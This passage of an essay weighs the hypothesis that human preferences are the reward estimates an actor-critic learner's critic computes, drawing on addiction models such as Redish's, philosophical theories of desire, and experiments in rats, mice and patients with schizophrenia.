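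In the worked example, an agent that kept taking heroin would always end up preferring it to reading, because 10 is more than 1. Many real users evidently stop before that happens, get less from the drug, or have something better to do than read. Circumstances also matter a great deal. Lee Robins followed American soldiers who had become addicted to narcotics in Vietnam and found that only about one in eight became addicted again within three years of coming home. A critic's estimates are specific to situations, so a high value learned in Vietnam need not carry over to life at home. But jobs and families also changed what else the men could do. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* argues that models based on prediction errors neglect such social and psychological influences and struggle to predict relapse or recovery.

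### Redish's model of an error that learning cannot cancel

In the worked example, the error when the drug acts falls from 10 to 9 to 8.1, and it would approach zero as V(H) approached 10. The neuroscientist David Redish proposed that addictive drugs prevent this. Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), kept the ordinary learning rule for natural rewards but changed the error for situations in which the agent receives a drug. Without discounting, his equation is:

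δ = the larger of [ r + V(next) − V(now) + D ] and D

D is the dopamine surge that the drug causes pharmacologically. The error can never fall below D, however high V(now) becomes, so the critic can learn to predict the drug's reward but cannot learn a value that cancels the surge.

In his simulations, Redish gave the drug an ordinary reward of 1 and a much smaller D of 0.025. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no further reward after the drug, V would pass 1, the limit for a natural reward of that size, at the 36th dose. Each later dose produces an error of 0.025, which raises V by 0.0025. V would reach 2 after about 400 more doses and would keep rising. The ordinary reward accounts for early use, and the slow accumulation for the later compulsion.

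Whether the simulated agent takes the drug depends on how large the competing reward is and how often it has taken the drug before. Drug use also falls as cost rises, but less steeply than use of natural rewards (a slope of −0.8 compared with −1.5).

Redish thought it highly unlikely that values in a real brain grow without limit. He also ran a version of the model in which dopamine became 1% less effective with each dose. The values stayed finite, and the behaviour was similar. He had built the model on assumptions about cocaine and extended it to heroin because opiates also raise dopamine, though indirectly. That extension is less secure if animals can find opioids rewarding without dopamine.

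### The blocking experiments

The model makes a prediction about an effect called blocking. Suppose a tone already predicts juice perfectly, and an experimenter then presents a light together with the tone, followed by the same juice. The juice produces no prediction error, so the animal learns nothing about the light. Recordings from monkeys' dopamine neurons are consistent with this account for natural rewards. With a drug, according to Redish, the error is never zero, so the animal should keep learning about the light. He concluded that blocking should not occur with cocaine.

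Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this in rats in 2007 and found that blocking does occur with cocaine. This counts against the prediction as Redish stated it, but is weaker evidence against the equation, because with his own numbers the predicted exception to blocking would be hard to detect. If the tone's value has already reached 1 and the learning rate is 0.1 for each signal, the light would have a value of only 0.05 after 20 presentations of tone and light together. The light's value would be about 0.5 in an animal that had learned about both signals together from the start. An experimenter would reasonably call this tenfold difference blocking. The result therefore rules out a large D more convincingly than a small one. Jaffe and colleagues later reported that blocking was absent in a subgroup of rats that responded strongly to nicotine, so drugs and individual animals may differ.

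Redish also predicted that an experienced animal would show two dopamine signals, one when a cue signals the drug and another when the drug arrives. He cited an experiment by Phillips and colleagues in which rats had learned to associate a light and sound with cocaine. Both the cue and the cocaine raised dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. That fits the model, but any drug that raises dopamine chemically should produce the second signal, whether or not it functions as an error in the critic.

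Other measurements suggest that expectation cancels part of the drug's effect. Cocaine raised dopamine less in animals whose cues made the drug certain than in animals whose cues left it uncertain. When the cue came without the drug, dopamine fell below its usual level. There is also evidence that prediction errors become weaker or less accurate in people and animals with a history of drug use. This suggests that long use changes the learning system in ways Redish's equation omits, though it doesn't directly contradict him, since his D is a surge at the moment of taking the drug.

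### Later models

Several later models keep the idea of a drug-induced error but allow blocking. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) adds a reward threshold that rises with long exposure to cocaine, and it predicts blocking.

Keramati and Gutkin (2013), in *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit*, divide decisions into levels, from abstract plans down to single movements. Each level learns partly from the value held at the level above it, and the drug adds an amount, D, to the prediction error at every step down. Because their equation sets no minimum on the error, the value at each level settles at a finite amount, D higher than the value at the level above. Once it has settled, a new signal presented with the old one gains no value, an effect called blocking. They predict full blocking only after long training,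 because the lower levels learn more slowly.

Their model also handles unpleasant consequences better. If the first dose is unpleasant enough to make r equal to −0.5 in Redish's equation, the expression in brackets is −0.475, but the error is the larger quantity, +0.025, so the drug gains value even though the experience was bad. Keramati and Gutkin object that earlier models make immediate punishment ineffective from the beginning, whereas rats ignore punishment only after prolonged use. In their simulations, a drug followed by a strong punishment soon acquires a negative value at the abstract levels, which control behaviour early on, so the agent stops before a habit can form. After long use, the lower levels can keep a positive value while the abstract ones are negative. This is their explanation for why some people go on taking a drug they want to give up.

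These levels complicate Herd's hypothesis, as do the several critics that Koszeghy and Passecker propose, and the levels' values can even differ in sign. But the levels don't support the commenter's argument about someone who has never used the drug, because without any doses there is no D to make those values differ.

Redish's view later became broader. In *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process*, Redish, Jensen and Johnson (2008) attribute addiction to faults that can arise in different parts of the decision-making system. In *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, Redish (2021) writes that even a definition of addiction remains elusive. An uncancelled dopamine error is now best regarded as one of several possible causes of addiction.

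If drugs produce such an error, the critic's estimate after use is a poor guide to how rewarding heroin is. In Redish's simulation, the drug never delivers more than 1 unit of ordinary reward, yet the critic's estimate, V, can rise to 2 and beyond. The agent eventually gives up larger rewards for the drug, which is why Redish calls addiction inherently irrational. Herd counted the never-user's avoidance among the actor's "generalization errors", but on Redish's model the critic's later estimate would be the mistaken one, even judged only by the reward the drug delivers.

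## What it means to prefer something

The second premise of the heroin argument, from the discussion of *Human preferences as RL critic values*, is that someone who has never used heroin does not act or plan in favour of it. Few people would contradict him about himself. But the argument also depends on a preference being a definite fact about him, so that we can ask whether the critic's estimate is the same fact.

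Philosophers have written more about desire than about preference. To prefer tea to coffee is roughly to desire tea more, so a person can desire something without preferring it. For example, someone who has never used heroin may be a little curious about it and still much prefer life without it.

### Dispositions to choose

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory of desire is that someone who desires a thing is disposed to do whatever he believes is likely to bring it about. For preference, this means being disposed to bring about A rather than B when he believes he could have either. By this standard, the never-user does not prefer heroin. A few doses might give him that disposition, but he doesn't have it now, just as wet clay isn't brittle even though firing it would make it so.

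The theory has well-known counterexamples. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he finds, but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. He is disposed to turn radios on, but he doesn't seem to want them on. Dennis Stampe imagined a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and who is so nervous that he serves that way. The theory also seems to leave out some desires. I can want a committee to decide in my favour regardless of what I do, and no action of mine would bring that about.

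In people, dispositions to choose can differ from the actor's action preferences, H, even though softmax converts one directly into the other in the textbook model. A never-user who refuses a pipe because he foresees withdrawal is using his world model, and he doesn't need a stored action preference for pipes. The agent in the worked example had an action preference of −3 for heroin, but an actor that had never faced the choice would have a preference of 0 for every option, and so would be indifferent between them, unless it generalised from something similar.

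Action preferences can also outlast a change of mind. Suppose that in one flat, a heroin user's actor has an action preference of +2 for taking the drug and −2 for leaving, which gives a 98% chance that he takes it. He moves away and stays clean for ten years. The simple actor changes H only for actions the agent takes, so both numbers stay the same. If he went back and his choice depended on the actor alone, the chance would still be 98%, even if he now sincerely prefers to abstain.

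### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish liking from "wanting", though the two usually go together. Liking is the pleasure an animal takes in something it has. "Wanting", in their special sense, is a pull towards something. A cue such as a sound or the sight of a needle can trigger it.

Holton and Berridge (2013), in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, explain how experimenters distinguish wanting from liking in rats. A rat wants food if it tries to get it. It likes the food if it sticks out its tongue and sucks its lips when it tastes it, as monkeys and human infants also do. Rats that had lost 98% of the dopamine neurons serving much of the striatum would have starved without tube feeding, but they still showed the usual signs of pleasure when food was in their mouths.

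Cindy Wyvell produced the opposite effect. She trained rats to press a lever for sugar and, on other days, taught them that a noise meant free sugar. She then injected amphetamine, which increases dopamine release, into the brains of some rats and an inert substance into the brains of the others. Without the noise, the two groups pressed equally often. When the noise sounded, both groups pressed more, but the amphetamine group pressed more than four times as often as before and over 50% more than the other rats. The increase lasted only as long as the noise. Amphetamine did not increase the rats' signs of pleasure when they tasted sugar.

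Holton and Berridge argue that the rats had no reason to expect better sugar each time the noise came on, so the amphetamine must have increased their wanting, not their expectation. A defender of the standard model could answer that the noise does raise V, since it predicts sugar, and that dopamine strengthens the effect of learned tendencies on action. The Opponent Actor Learning model works roughly this way. But even on that account, two animals with the same reward estimate can differ greatly in how hard they try.

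Wanting can also stay high long after the drug has worn off. Wyvell gave other rats amphetamine and then kept them off it for ten days. When these rats heard the noise, they still pressed twice as often as rats that had never had the drug.

Holton and Berridge also propose a model of how wants form. An animal samples a food several times and keeps a running average of how good it has been:

new average = old average + (latest sample − old average) ÷ number of samples

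Two strawberries worth 6 and 8 have an average value of 7. A third worth only 1 lowers the average to 7 + (1 − 7) ÷ 3 = 5. The difference in brackets has the same form as a simple prediction error, and a critic could use this updating rule to learn what to expect from strawberries. Holton and Berridge think the brain uses the rule to set how strongly the animal wants strawberries, without forming any belief about them. They compare the part that computes the difference to the critic, and the part that holds the want and acts on it to the actor. On this view, an addict's craving is in the actor, as the commenter said.

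This kind of wanting is still not what most people mean by preference. Someone who wants to visit St Petersburg will lose that wish if they come to think Moscow would be better, but a craving for a drug can persist even when the person believes the drug is harmful or will bring no pleasure. We would not say that cocaine addicts prefer pebbles, though some search for white specks that turn out to be pebbles or sugar grains.

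People can also refuse what they crave. Smokers on aeroplanes wait until they land. Airline pilots and anaesthetists who have been caught using drugs, and who would lose their jobs if they failed a random test, are remarkably good at giving up. Someone who has never used heroin has no such craving to resist, because he has never experienced a cue that was followed by heroin.

### How desirable a thought seems now

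Steve Byrnes defines desire more broadly. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he describes a "desirability function", which takes a plan, a scenario or a thought and returns how desirable it is. Desires in this sense include wanting to get out of debt and being unable to resist another cigarette, and the person need not approve of a desire or even be aware of it. Byrnes holds that the brain always chooses the more desirable of two available plans, and he means this to be almost true by definition. If a woman says she exercised although she didn't want to, he would answer that she must have found a way of thinking about exercise that made it desirable on balance.

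If we define preference that way, no one can ever act against a preference. An addict who hates his addiction would count as preferring heroin every time he took it. Few people would accept that as a description of what he prefers, though it may be a good description of what his brain computed.

Byrnes allows that how desirable a plan seems can depend on how the person thinks about it. He imagines someone choosing one of three sets of plates as a prize: five lovely plates, the same five plus ten ugly ones, or five plates that are merely OK. Some people might prefer the set of fifteen to the five lovely plates because they get more, the OK plates to the set of fifteen because the average quality is better, and the lovely plates to the OK ones. Their preferences would then be circular. He doesn't know of anyone who has run this exact experiment, but if he is right, a person may have no settled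 preference between heroin and abstinence until they think about them in a particular way.

Byrnes pictures learning as a little demon that edits an agent's desires. If a scenario has 10 points of desire but brings −5 points of reward, the demon lowers the desire to bring it closer to the reward. The desires in this picture correspond to learned predictions of reward, so this sense of preference is the closest to Herd's hypothesis. The match isn't perfect, because in Byrnes's fuller account the brainstem and hypothalamus combine the learned predictions according to the state of the body. The prediction that a plan will lead to a large meal makes the plan more desirable to a hungry person and less desirable to someone who has just overeaten.

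Byrnes also distinguishes liking something now from finding it rewarding later. (He uses "like" in its everyday sense, not for Berridge's pleasure reaction.) He thinks people can't like or dislike something they have never conceived of, even if they would enjoy it when they encountered it. A reader suggested that someone who enjoys the affection of two species of cat must already like a similar third species that she has never heard of. Byrnes replied that she doesn't like or dislike it yet. He expects that a woman would say no if you asked whether she already thought her boyfriend was cute a year before she first saw him.

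Unlike her, the person who has never taken the drug has heard of it. But he too can be indifferent to taking it, or hate the idea, and still find it rewarding if he does.

Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, reaches a similar result by way of pleasure. He argues that to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in it when you imagine it. He rejects the view that desire is a disposition to feel pleased when you believe the thing has happened. On this account, a man who shudders at the thought of heroin doesn't desire it, even if he would be delighted to find that he had taken some.

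### What a person endorses

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew attention to the desires people have about their own desires. In *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Sider defines your will as the desire that succeeds in producing action, and a second-order volition as wanting a particular desire to be your will. Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves the drug and wants the craving not to move him to act, but it does. Frankfurt also describes a willing addict, and a "wanton" addict who has no view about which of his desires should move him to act.

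Frankfurt was writing about free will. As Pomona College course notes explain, he thinks the unwilling addict's will is unfree because it is not the will the addict wants to have. Saying that the addict's real preference is the one he endorses goes a step further, but the step is natural. If the addict's sister asked him what he would prefer, he would probably say he wants to stop.

Requiring endorsement is too strict for a general theory of preference, though. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Frankfurt II* notes that Frankfurt counts children and all non-human animals as wantons. If only endorsed desires were preferences, the monkeys that sought early information about their water would have had no preference for that information. In 1975 Gary Watson also objected that second-order desires are only more desires, so it is unclear why they should have special authority.

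Still, endorsement captures something about the never-user that the other accounts leave out. Byrnes says he wouldn't mind if he came to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. Many people think of heroin in the second way. They dislike what it might do to their desires, and knowing they would be content afterwards doesn't reassure them.

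### Schroeder's reward theory of desire

On every account so far, the never-user has the attitude he says he has. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder defends a theory on which the never-user could be wrong about this. Schroeder presented it in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and developed it with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). They hold that to desire P for its own sake is "to constitute P as a reward".

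"Reward" here means something that triggers a particular kind of learning, whether or not anyone has earned or noticed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's version is that an organism desires P if it uses representations of P to drive reward-based learning. A representation is whatever in the brain stands for P, such as a perception or thought of it. Arpaly and Schroeder give the example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer who takes a matching step backwards and sees his partner smile. If his brain responds to the smile with a positive learning signal, he desires the smile or something it signifies, such as her approval.

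Schroeder identifies the desire for P with a lasting organisation of the reward system, which produces the reward signal when a representation of P occurs. The desire is not the signal itself, since people keep their desires while they are asleep. In actor-critic terms, the desire is closest to the arrangement that determines which outcomes contribute to r, and is neither V nor H. This arrangement need not be entirely innate, because Schroeder's account includes representations in the cortex and allows new desires to form.

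Schroeder argues that desire may be a natural kind, as water is. People could recognise water long before anyone knew its chemical composition. Schroeder begins with the familiar effects of desire on action, feeling and thought, and looks for their common cause in the brain, which he thinks is the dopamine-releasing reward system. If he is right, having these effects is not what makes something a desire, and people can be wrong about what they desire.

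In *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, Pober (2024) tests the theory with the example of Marge, who has never eaten frog legs and finds the thought disgusting. She tries them out of politeness and loves them. On Schroeder's theory, she seems to have desired frog legs all along. A defender can say she desired something more general, such as things that taste like chicken, and didn't know frog legs were among them. In the same way, the never-user might desire relief or bodily pleasure without realising how much of it heroin would give him. The second premise would then be less secure than it looks.

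But the theory doesn't imply that the never-user desires heroin merely because the drug would set off dopamine. To desire something, a person must have a representation of it that drives the learning, and a drug can produce a learning signal without one. Even if he does desire the pleasure of heroin, he may have stronger desires for his health and his friends. According to the theory, he would then desire what heroin provides but not prefer, overall, to take it.

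A critical review of Schroeder's 2004 book *Three Faces of Desire*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, contains more general objections to the theory. The reviewer argues that Schroeder confuses two meanings of "reward", the psychologist's cause of reinforcement and the ordinary idea of something given for merit or effort. The reviewer also finds it strange to say that a hungry child reaching for a roll wants it only as a means. Schroeder has to say this because the child's interest in food varies with appetite, and he thinks the underlying desire is for a stable level of things like blood sugar. The reviewer adds that dopamine carries a mixture of information, including novelty and uncertainty, and that 14% of midbrain dopamine neurons fire in response to unpleasant events.

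The Stanford Encyclopedia also points out that, under Schroeder's theory, a creature that could not move or feel would have desires as long as it could represent things and learn in the right way. Schroeder can accept this odd consequence, since he denies that desires must have their usual effects, but many people would take it as a reason to reject the theory.

Pober's main objection is that desires typically cause people to try to get things, so a desire has to have its effect before the thing arrives, but the brain can register a reward only after it arrives. He therefore identifies a desire with the reward system's *expectation* that something will be rewarding. In his example, Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child. Years later his mouth waters as he unwraps one, but it turns out to be far too sweet. Pober says that Homer did want the bar, although on Schroeder's theory he didn't. The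 expectation has to be in the reward system, so Marge's belief that she will hate frog legs doesn't count.

This is very close to Herd's hypothesis. Arpaly and Schroeder had considered and rejected the idea because predictions, unlike desires, can be true or false. Pober answers that the difference is in how we use the two states. If I believe it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow and wake up to clouds, I should give up the belief, but if I want it to be sunny and have a weather machine, I should turn on the machine.

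That answer helps, but V behaves partly like a belief and partly like a desire. When the Milky Way disappoints Homer, the error lowers V until it matches the taste, just as we revise a belief to fit the facts. If Herd is right about planning, V also leads Homer to buy the bar, as a desire would. Pober has shown that one state could play both roles, but not that we should call the whole state a desire.

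The two theories also differ about addiction. Arpaly and Schroeder think that addictive drugs distort the expectation of reward and drive the addict's behaviour with a force out of proportion to his desire for the drug, which makes him less blameworthy. For Pober, the inflated expectation *is* the desire, so this particular excuse fails. Both sides rely on findings by Berridge and Robinson, who don't accept that the relevant brain systems compute expected and received reward.

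### Four people

These accounts are easier to compare if we apply them to three more people as well as the never-user. The contented user takes heroin and is happy to want it. The unwilling addict takes it but wishes the craving did not move him. The former addict has not taken it for years and intends never to take it again, but still craves it when something reminds him of it. The table shows whether each person prefers heroin to going without, according to each account. The two reward theories are about desire, so their rows show whether the person desires heroin.

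| Account | Never-user | Contented user | Unwilling addict | Former addict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition to choose | No | Yes | Yes, usually | No, though he may lapse |
| Actor's action preferences | No | Yes | Yes | Probably, in his old surroundings |
| Cue-triggered "wanting" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, when a cue appears |
| Desirability of the thought | No | Yes | Yes, when he takes it | No, while he abstains |
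| Endorsement | No | Yes | No | No |
| Schroeder's reward theory | Unclear | Yes | Yes, but less than his behaviour suggests | Probably |
| Pober's revised theory | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Probably, in his old surroundings |
| *For comparison: is the critic's estimate high?* | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Probably, in his old surroundings |

The first five accounts agree about the never-user and the contented user, but disagree about the other two cases. So the commenter's second premise is fairly well supported, but the never-user is a poor test case because his critic probably doesn't assign heroin a high value either.

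If preferences are the actor's action preferences (H), the argument's conclusion is true but trivial. Actor-critic models define H and the critic's reward estimate (V) as separate quantities, so the heroin example isn't needed to show that they differ.

If preferences are dispositions to choose or endorsed desires, the argument works against anyone who equates them with the reward signal heroin would produce, but not against Herd. The former addict is a better counterexample if preferences are dispositions to choose, because his critic may still assign a high value to heroin in his old flat even though he stays away from the flat. But he may stay away because his critic assigns a low value to the whole plan of going back, so whether the counterexample works depends on what the critic does when people plan.

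If preferring something means cue-triggered wanting, the example of the never-user doesn't settle the question, because he lacks the want and probably lacks the high estimate too. Wyvell's rats are more relevant evidence. If it means finding the thought of something desirable, the example is almost no problem for Herd, since low learned estimates would largely lead us to expect low desirability. On Schroeder's theory, the second premise is uncertain.

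The unwilling addict is Herd's hardest case on endorsement. The addict's critic rates the next dose highly, but he doesn't want that estimate to move him. Herd could reply, as he did about *Trainspotting*, that the critic also gives a very low value to an addict's life, so the wish to stop is a critic's estimate too. That is reasonable, but the addict then has two estimates that favour opposite choices. If his preference is the one that controls his behaviour, he prefers heroin, which he would deny. If it is the one he endorses, then his preference depends on his endorsement as well as the critic's estimate.

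## Experiments in which learned values and choices come apart

The critic's estimates and an agent's choices can diverge in addicts who want to stop, but such addicts are unusual agents, and drugs may disturb the learning system itself. The two can also diverge when the rewards are only juice or small amounts of money. The equations explain why, and experimenters have tested some of the consequences.

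### Why the critic and the actor can disagree

The critic's estimate, V, is the reward expected in a situation given how the agent currently behaves, and it doesn't rank the available actions. *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) describes a learner with four possible actions, which bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. While the learner chooses at random, V settles at the average, 2.25. Once the learner always takes a three-drop action, V is 3.

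The actor's action preferences don't fully rank the actions either. The algorithm eventually breaks the tie between the two best actions, and the preferences may end up as 0, 0, 1 and 0. These values show what the agent will do, but not that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first. Hayden and Niv conclude that if the basal ganglia work this way, nobody could read the value of an action from either the actor or the critic.

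The two components may also learn at different speeds. Suppose the critic's learning rate is 0.5 and the actor's is 0.05. Under the simple update rule, in a task with a single step:

total change in the action preferences = (actor's rate ÷ critic's rate) × change in V

In a hypothetical example, an animal has long pressed a lever for one unit of juice. The critic's estimate V is 1, and the actor's preference H(press) exceeds H(wait) by 4, so the animal presses 98% of the time. When the experimenter disconnects the juice, the next three presses produce prediction errors of −1, −0.5 and −0.25, and V falls to 0.125. The gap between the action preferences falls only to 3.91, so the animal still presses 98% of the time. By the time V reaches zero, the gap will have shrunk by 0.1 at most. No errors remain after that, so this actor would keep pressing indefinitely. If the critic learned faster,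 the errors would shrink sooner and correct the actor even less. Real animals do stop, perhaps because pressing takes effort.

Third, the actor and critic may disagree because they receive different information. Tsurumi and Morita (2025), in *A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods*, simulated agents in small mazes and described each place to them in one of two ways. The plain code treats every place as unrelated to the others. The successor representation describes a place by the places that tend to follow it, so neighbouring places have similar descriptions. In mazes with dead ends, agents with different codes behaved differently even though their critics learned nearly the same values (V). Actors with the successor representation learned some wrong moves in the dead ends, because what they learned in one place carried over to its neighbours.

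That is only a simulation, but the anatomy makes it somewhat plausible. Tsurumi and Morita point out that the ventral striatum receives input from the hippocampus, which may compute something like the successor representation, while the dorsolateral striatum receives more information about sensation and movement.

Their mazes also show how an agent can consistently choose one move over another when their values differ only slightly. The agents discount each further move by a factor of 0.8. If a goal worth 1 is twelve moves away, the right move has a value of 0.8¹¹, or 0.086. A wrong move that adds two extra moves has a value of 0.8¹³, or 0.055. An agent that put these two values directly into softmax, with the scaling used in the simulations, would choose the right move 50.8% of the time. An actor's preference for the right move can keep growing until the agent almost always chooses it. In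 the simulations, the actor-critic agents learned to reach the goal much faster than agents that chose from action values.

### Winning money and avoiding a loss

Because prediction errors train the actor, avoiding an expected loss can strengthen a choice as much as winning money does.

Suppose a volunteer sees two pairs of pictures. In the gain pair, one picture wins 5 cents on 90% of trials and the other on 10%. In the loss pair, one picture loses 5 cents on only 10% of trials and the other on 90%. The average outcomes are +4.5 and +0.5 cents in the gain pair, and −0.5 and −4.5 cents in the loss pair. Let p be the current probability of choosing the better picture of a pair. In the fuller actor-critic algorithm, which Tsurumi and Morita also use:

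average change in H(better) = α × p × (1 − p) × (average outcome of better − average outcome of worse)

V shifts the errors for both pictures by the same amount, so it cancels out. The difference in brackets is 4 cents in both pairs. With p at 0.5 and α at 0.1, the first trial in either pair raises H for the better picture by an average of 0.1 and lowers H for the worse one by the same amount.

Now offer the volunteer the frequent winner and the frequent loss avoider together. An actor that compared the numbers it had learned in the old pairs would be indifferent between them. Yet one earns 4.5 cents on average and the other loses half a cent. The critic's estimates preserve the difference, since V approaches +4.5 for the gain pair and −0.5 for the loss pair. (Under the simpler rule in the juice example, the actor would keep some trace of it too, because a first win produces an error of +5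 and a first avoided loss produces none.)

James Gold and colleagues ran this test in *Negative Symptoms and the Failure to Represent the Expected Reward Value of Actions* (2012) to explain the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation and pleasure. They recruited 28 healthy volunteers and 47 clinically stable patients, whom they grouped by the severity of their negative symptoms. Participants learned four pairs of landscape pictures, two involving monetary gains and two involving losses. They then chose between new combinations of the pictures without feedback.

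Healthy volunteers tended to choose a picture that had frequently brought a win over one that had frequently avoided a loss. Patients with severe negative symptoms failed to distinguish between the two. The review *Mechanisms Underlying Motivational Dysfunction in Schizophrenia* adds that these patients had learned poorly from the 90% rewards but had learned normally to avoid losses. An actor-critic model described these patients' choices better, while the other participants' choices also reflected the expected value of each picture.

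All of Gold's patients were taking antipsychotic drugs, most of which block dopamine receptors, so the medication might have caused the effect. In *Using Computational Modeling to Capture Schizophrenia-Specific Reinforcement Learning Differences* (2022), Geana, Barch and colleagues repeated the experiment with 120 medicated patients, 44 patients who had taken no antipsychotics for at least a month, 60 people with bipolar disorder and 72 healthy volunteers. On the crucial pair, the healthy group chose the frequent winner 64.5% of the time and the unmedicated patients chose it 54.5% of the time.

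The results for all participants together are even more relevant to the dispute about values and preferences. The table compares them with what we would expect from each kind of learning, using the average outcomes of the 90% pictures.

| Frequent winner against | Difference in average outcome | Difference in the actor's preferences | Chose the frequent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare winner | 4 cents | Large | 83.1% |
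| Frequent loser | 9 cents | Equally large | 84.5% |
| Frequent loss avoider | 5 cents | None | 62% |

People found it much harder to choose between options whose expected values differed by 5 cents than between options that differed by 4 cents. If they chose by expected value alone, the 5-cent choice should have been at least as easy. Raising the difference from 4 cents to 9 did not significantly change accuracy, although accuracy may have been near its maximum in both cases. An actor alone would have produced 50% accuracy in the last row, so people seem to use both kinds of learning.

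Geana and colleagues estimated the mixture with a formula:

strength of a choice = (1 − c) × actor's preference + c × expected value

The average c was 0.69 in healthy volunteers, 0.48 in medicated patients and 0.55 in unmedicated patients. When the actor's preferences for two pictures are equal, only the expected-value term favours one of them, and its effect on a typical medicated patient would be about 70% as large as on a healthy volunteer. The bipolar group did not differ significantly from either the healthy group or the patients with schizophrenia, so it is unclear how specific the effect is to schizophrenia.

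The connection with motivation is less certain. Geana and colleagues found only a weak, statistically nonsignificant association between a lower c and loss of motivation or pleasure. *Deficits in reinforcement learning but no link to apathy* tested 64 patients and 19 healthy people on a similar task and did not find Gold's association. But the argument about preferences doesn't depend on a theory of schizophrenia, only on the finding that people choose partly from tendencies that don't reflect what an option is worth.

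The same arithmetic implies that people will sometimes choose the worse option. In the example, the first trial lowers the actor's preference for the rare winner and raises it for the frequent loss avoider, although only the rare winner makes money on average. Stefano Palminteri and colleagues found this mistake in *Contextual modulation of value learning in reward and punishment* (2015). Their volunteers tended to choose the less punishing picture of a losing pair over the less rewarding picture of a winning pair. Palminteri's group explained this by values that people learn relative to the average for the situation, so Hayden and Niv go a little too far in considering it impossible to explain by value learning. But such relative values are very close to what an actor stores.

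### Error signals for policies, situations and actions

Brain scans offer another way to find out what people learn. In *Signals in Human Striatum Are Appropriate for Policy Update Rather than Value Prediction* (2011), Li and Daw had volunteers choose repeatedly between two options and showed them the outcomes of both each time. Someone who keeps a separate value for each option should compare each outcome with what they expected from that option. Someone who learns a policy only has to become more or less likely to repeat the choice they just made. A win on the chosen option is a reason to repeat it, and a win on the other is a reason to switch.

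Activity in the striatum was consistent with learning a policy. Rewards that participants obtained and rewards they had passed up affected this activity in opposite directions, and the amount they expected had no detectable effect. This last result is hard to reconcile with models that learn separate action values, and also with the standard actor-critic model, whose prediction error subtracts the expected reward, V.

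A later experiment, *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making*, did find an effect of expectation. Striatal activity rose with the difference between the obtained and forgone outcomes, and fell as the expected relative value of the chosen option rose. Both studies suggest relative learning, but their results differ on whether the signal is a full prediction error.

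Errors about situations are hard to distinguish from errors about actions, because a good situation usually contains a good action. Colas, Pauli and colleagues (2017), in *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain mediate learning*, designed a task to separate them. Participants chose an arrow on some trials and only watched on others. Both kinds of trial led to the same pictures, which then led to money or nothing, so participants could learn what a picture was worth without making a choice.

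Colas and colleagues scanned 39 people and excluded four whose choices showed no sensitivity to the outcomes. Of the remaining 35, 20 learned well and chose correctly on about 71% of trials, while the other 15 did so on 53%. The model that best described the choices, out of 22, had an actor, a critic and a separate learner of action values. Errors about situations appeared in the substantia nigra, which contains many dopamine neurons, and in the ventral and dorsal striatum. Errors about actions also appeared throughout the striatum. The researchers had expected a clearer separation, with errors about situations in ventral areas and errors about actions in dorsal ones.

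If the model is right, the brain learns some values that rank actions directly. This would help someone who wanted to identify preferences with learned predictions of reward, but they would have to use these action values rather than V alone, and still explain the part of choice that comes from the actor.

### Cocaine and a damaged critic

Cocaine can make a difference between the components easier to see. In 2007, Takahashi and colleagues recorded neural activity in rats that had learned to respond to one smell and hold back after another, and then had to learn the reverse. In normal rats, activity in the ventral striatum changed quickly and followed whether the predicted outcome was good or bad, while activity in the dorsolateral striatum changed more slowly and followed the rat's responses. This gives some support to Herd's guess that the critic learns faster. In rats previously exposed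 to cocaine, the learned signals were weaker in the ventral striatum and stronger in the dorsolateral striatum.

The following year, in *Silencing the Critics*, Takahashi, Schoenbaum and Niv interpreted these results as damage to the critic. As an extreme case, suppose V is stuck at zero in the lever example. Every press for juice then produces an error of 1, however often the animal has pressed before. With a learning rate of 0.1, H(press) reaches 10 after 100 presses, whereas with a working critic it would have levelled off near 1. If the juice then stops, the error is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0, so H(press) stays at 10. The animal would keep an extremely strong tendency to press even though its reward estimate is still zero.

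Weak signals in the ventral striatum don't prove that V is zero, and the three authors described more than one kind of damage that would fit the recordings. Their account also differs from Redish's, in which the drug inflates the critic's estimates. Both could be true if cocaine inflates the value of drug-related situations and impairs learning about everything else.

### A dopamine signal for repetition

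The standard model assumes that the error which trains the actor is about reward. Greenstreet and colleagues, in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025), reported another kind of error in mice. An action prediction error is the difference between what the animal does and what it was likely to do. A simple rule for it would be:

new habit strength = old strength + α × (1 if the animal took the action, otherwise 0, − old strength)

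A mouse that goes left nine times out of ten when it hears a low sound will end up with a habit strength of about 0.9, whether going left brings one drop of water or three.

Greenstreet and colleagues trained mice to go left or right depending on a sound. They found that dopamine in the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part, matched an action prediction error, the difference between the action a mouse takes and the action predicted from its past behavior. Manipulating this signal changed how strongly the mice connected sounds with actions. The mice could not have learned the task from this signal alone, since it would strengthen whatever they did. According to the researchers, reward prediction errors elsewhere in the striatum first direct the mouse towards the rewarded action, and action prediction errors then make the association stable.

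Other researchers have linked dopamine in the tail of the striatum to threats, so this may not be its only function. Herd had already accepted that habits are an exception to his hypothesis. But if the finding holds in people, the exception may be large, because this system could gradually take over any behaviour a person repeats.

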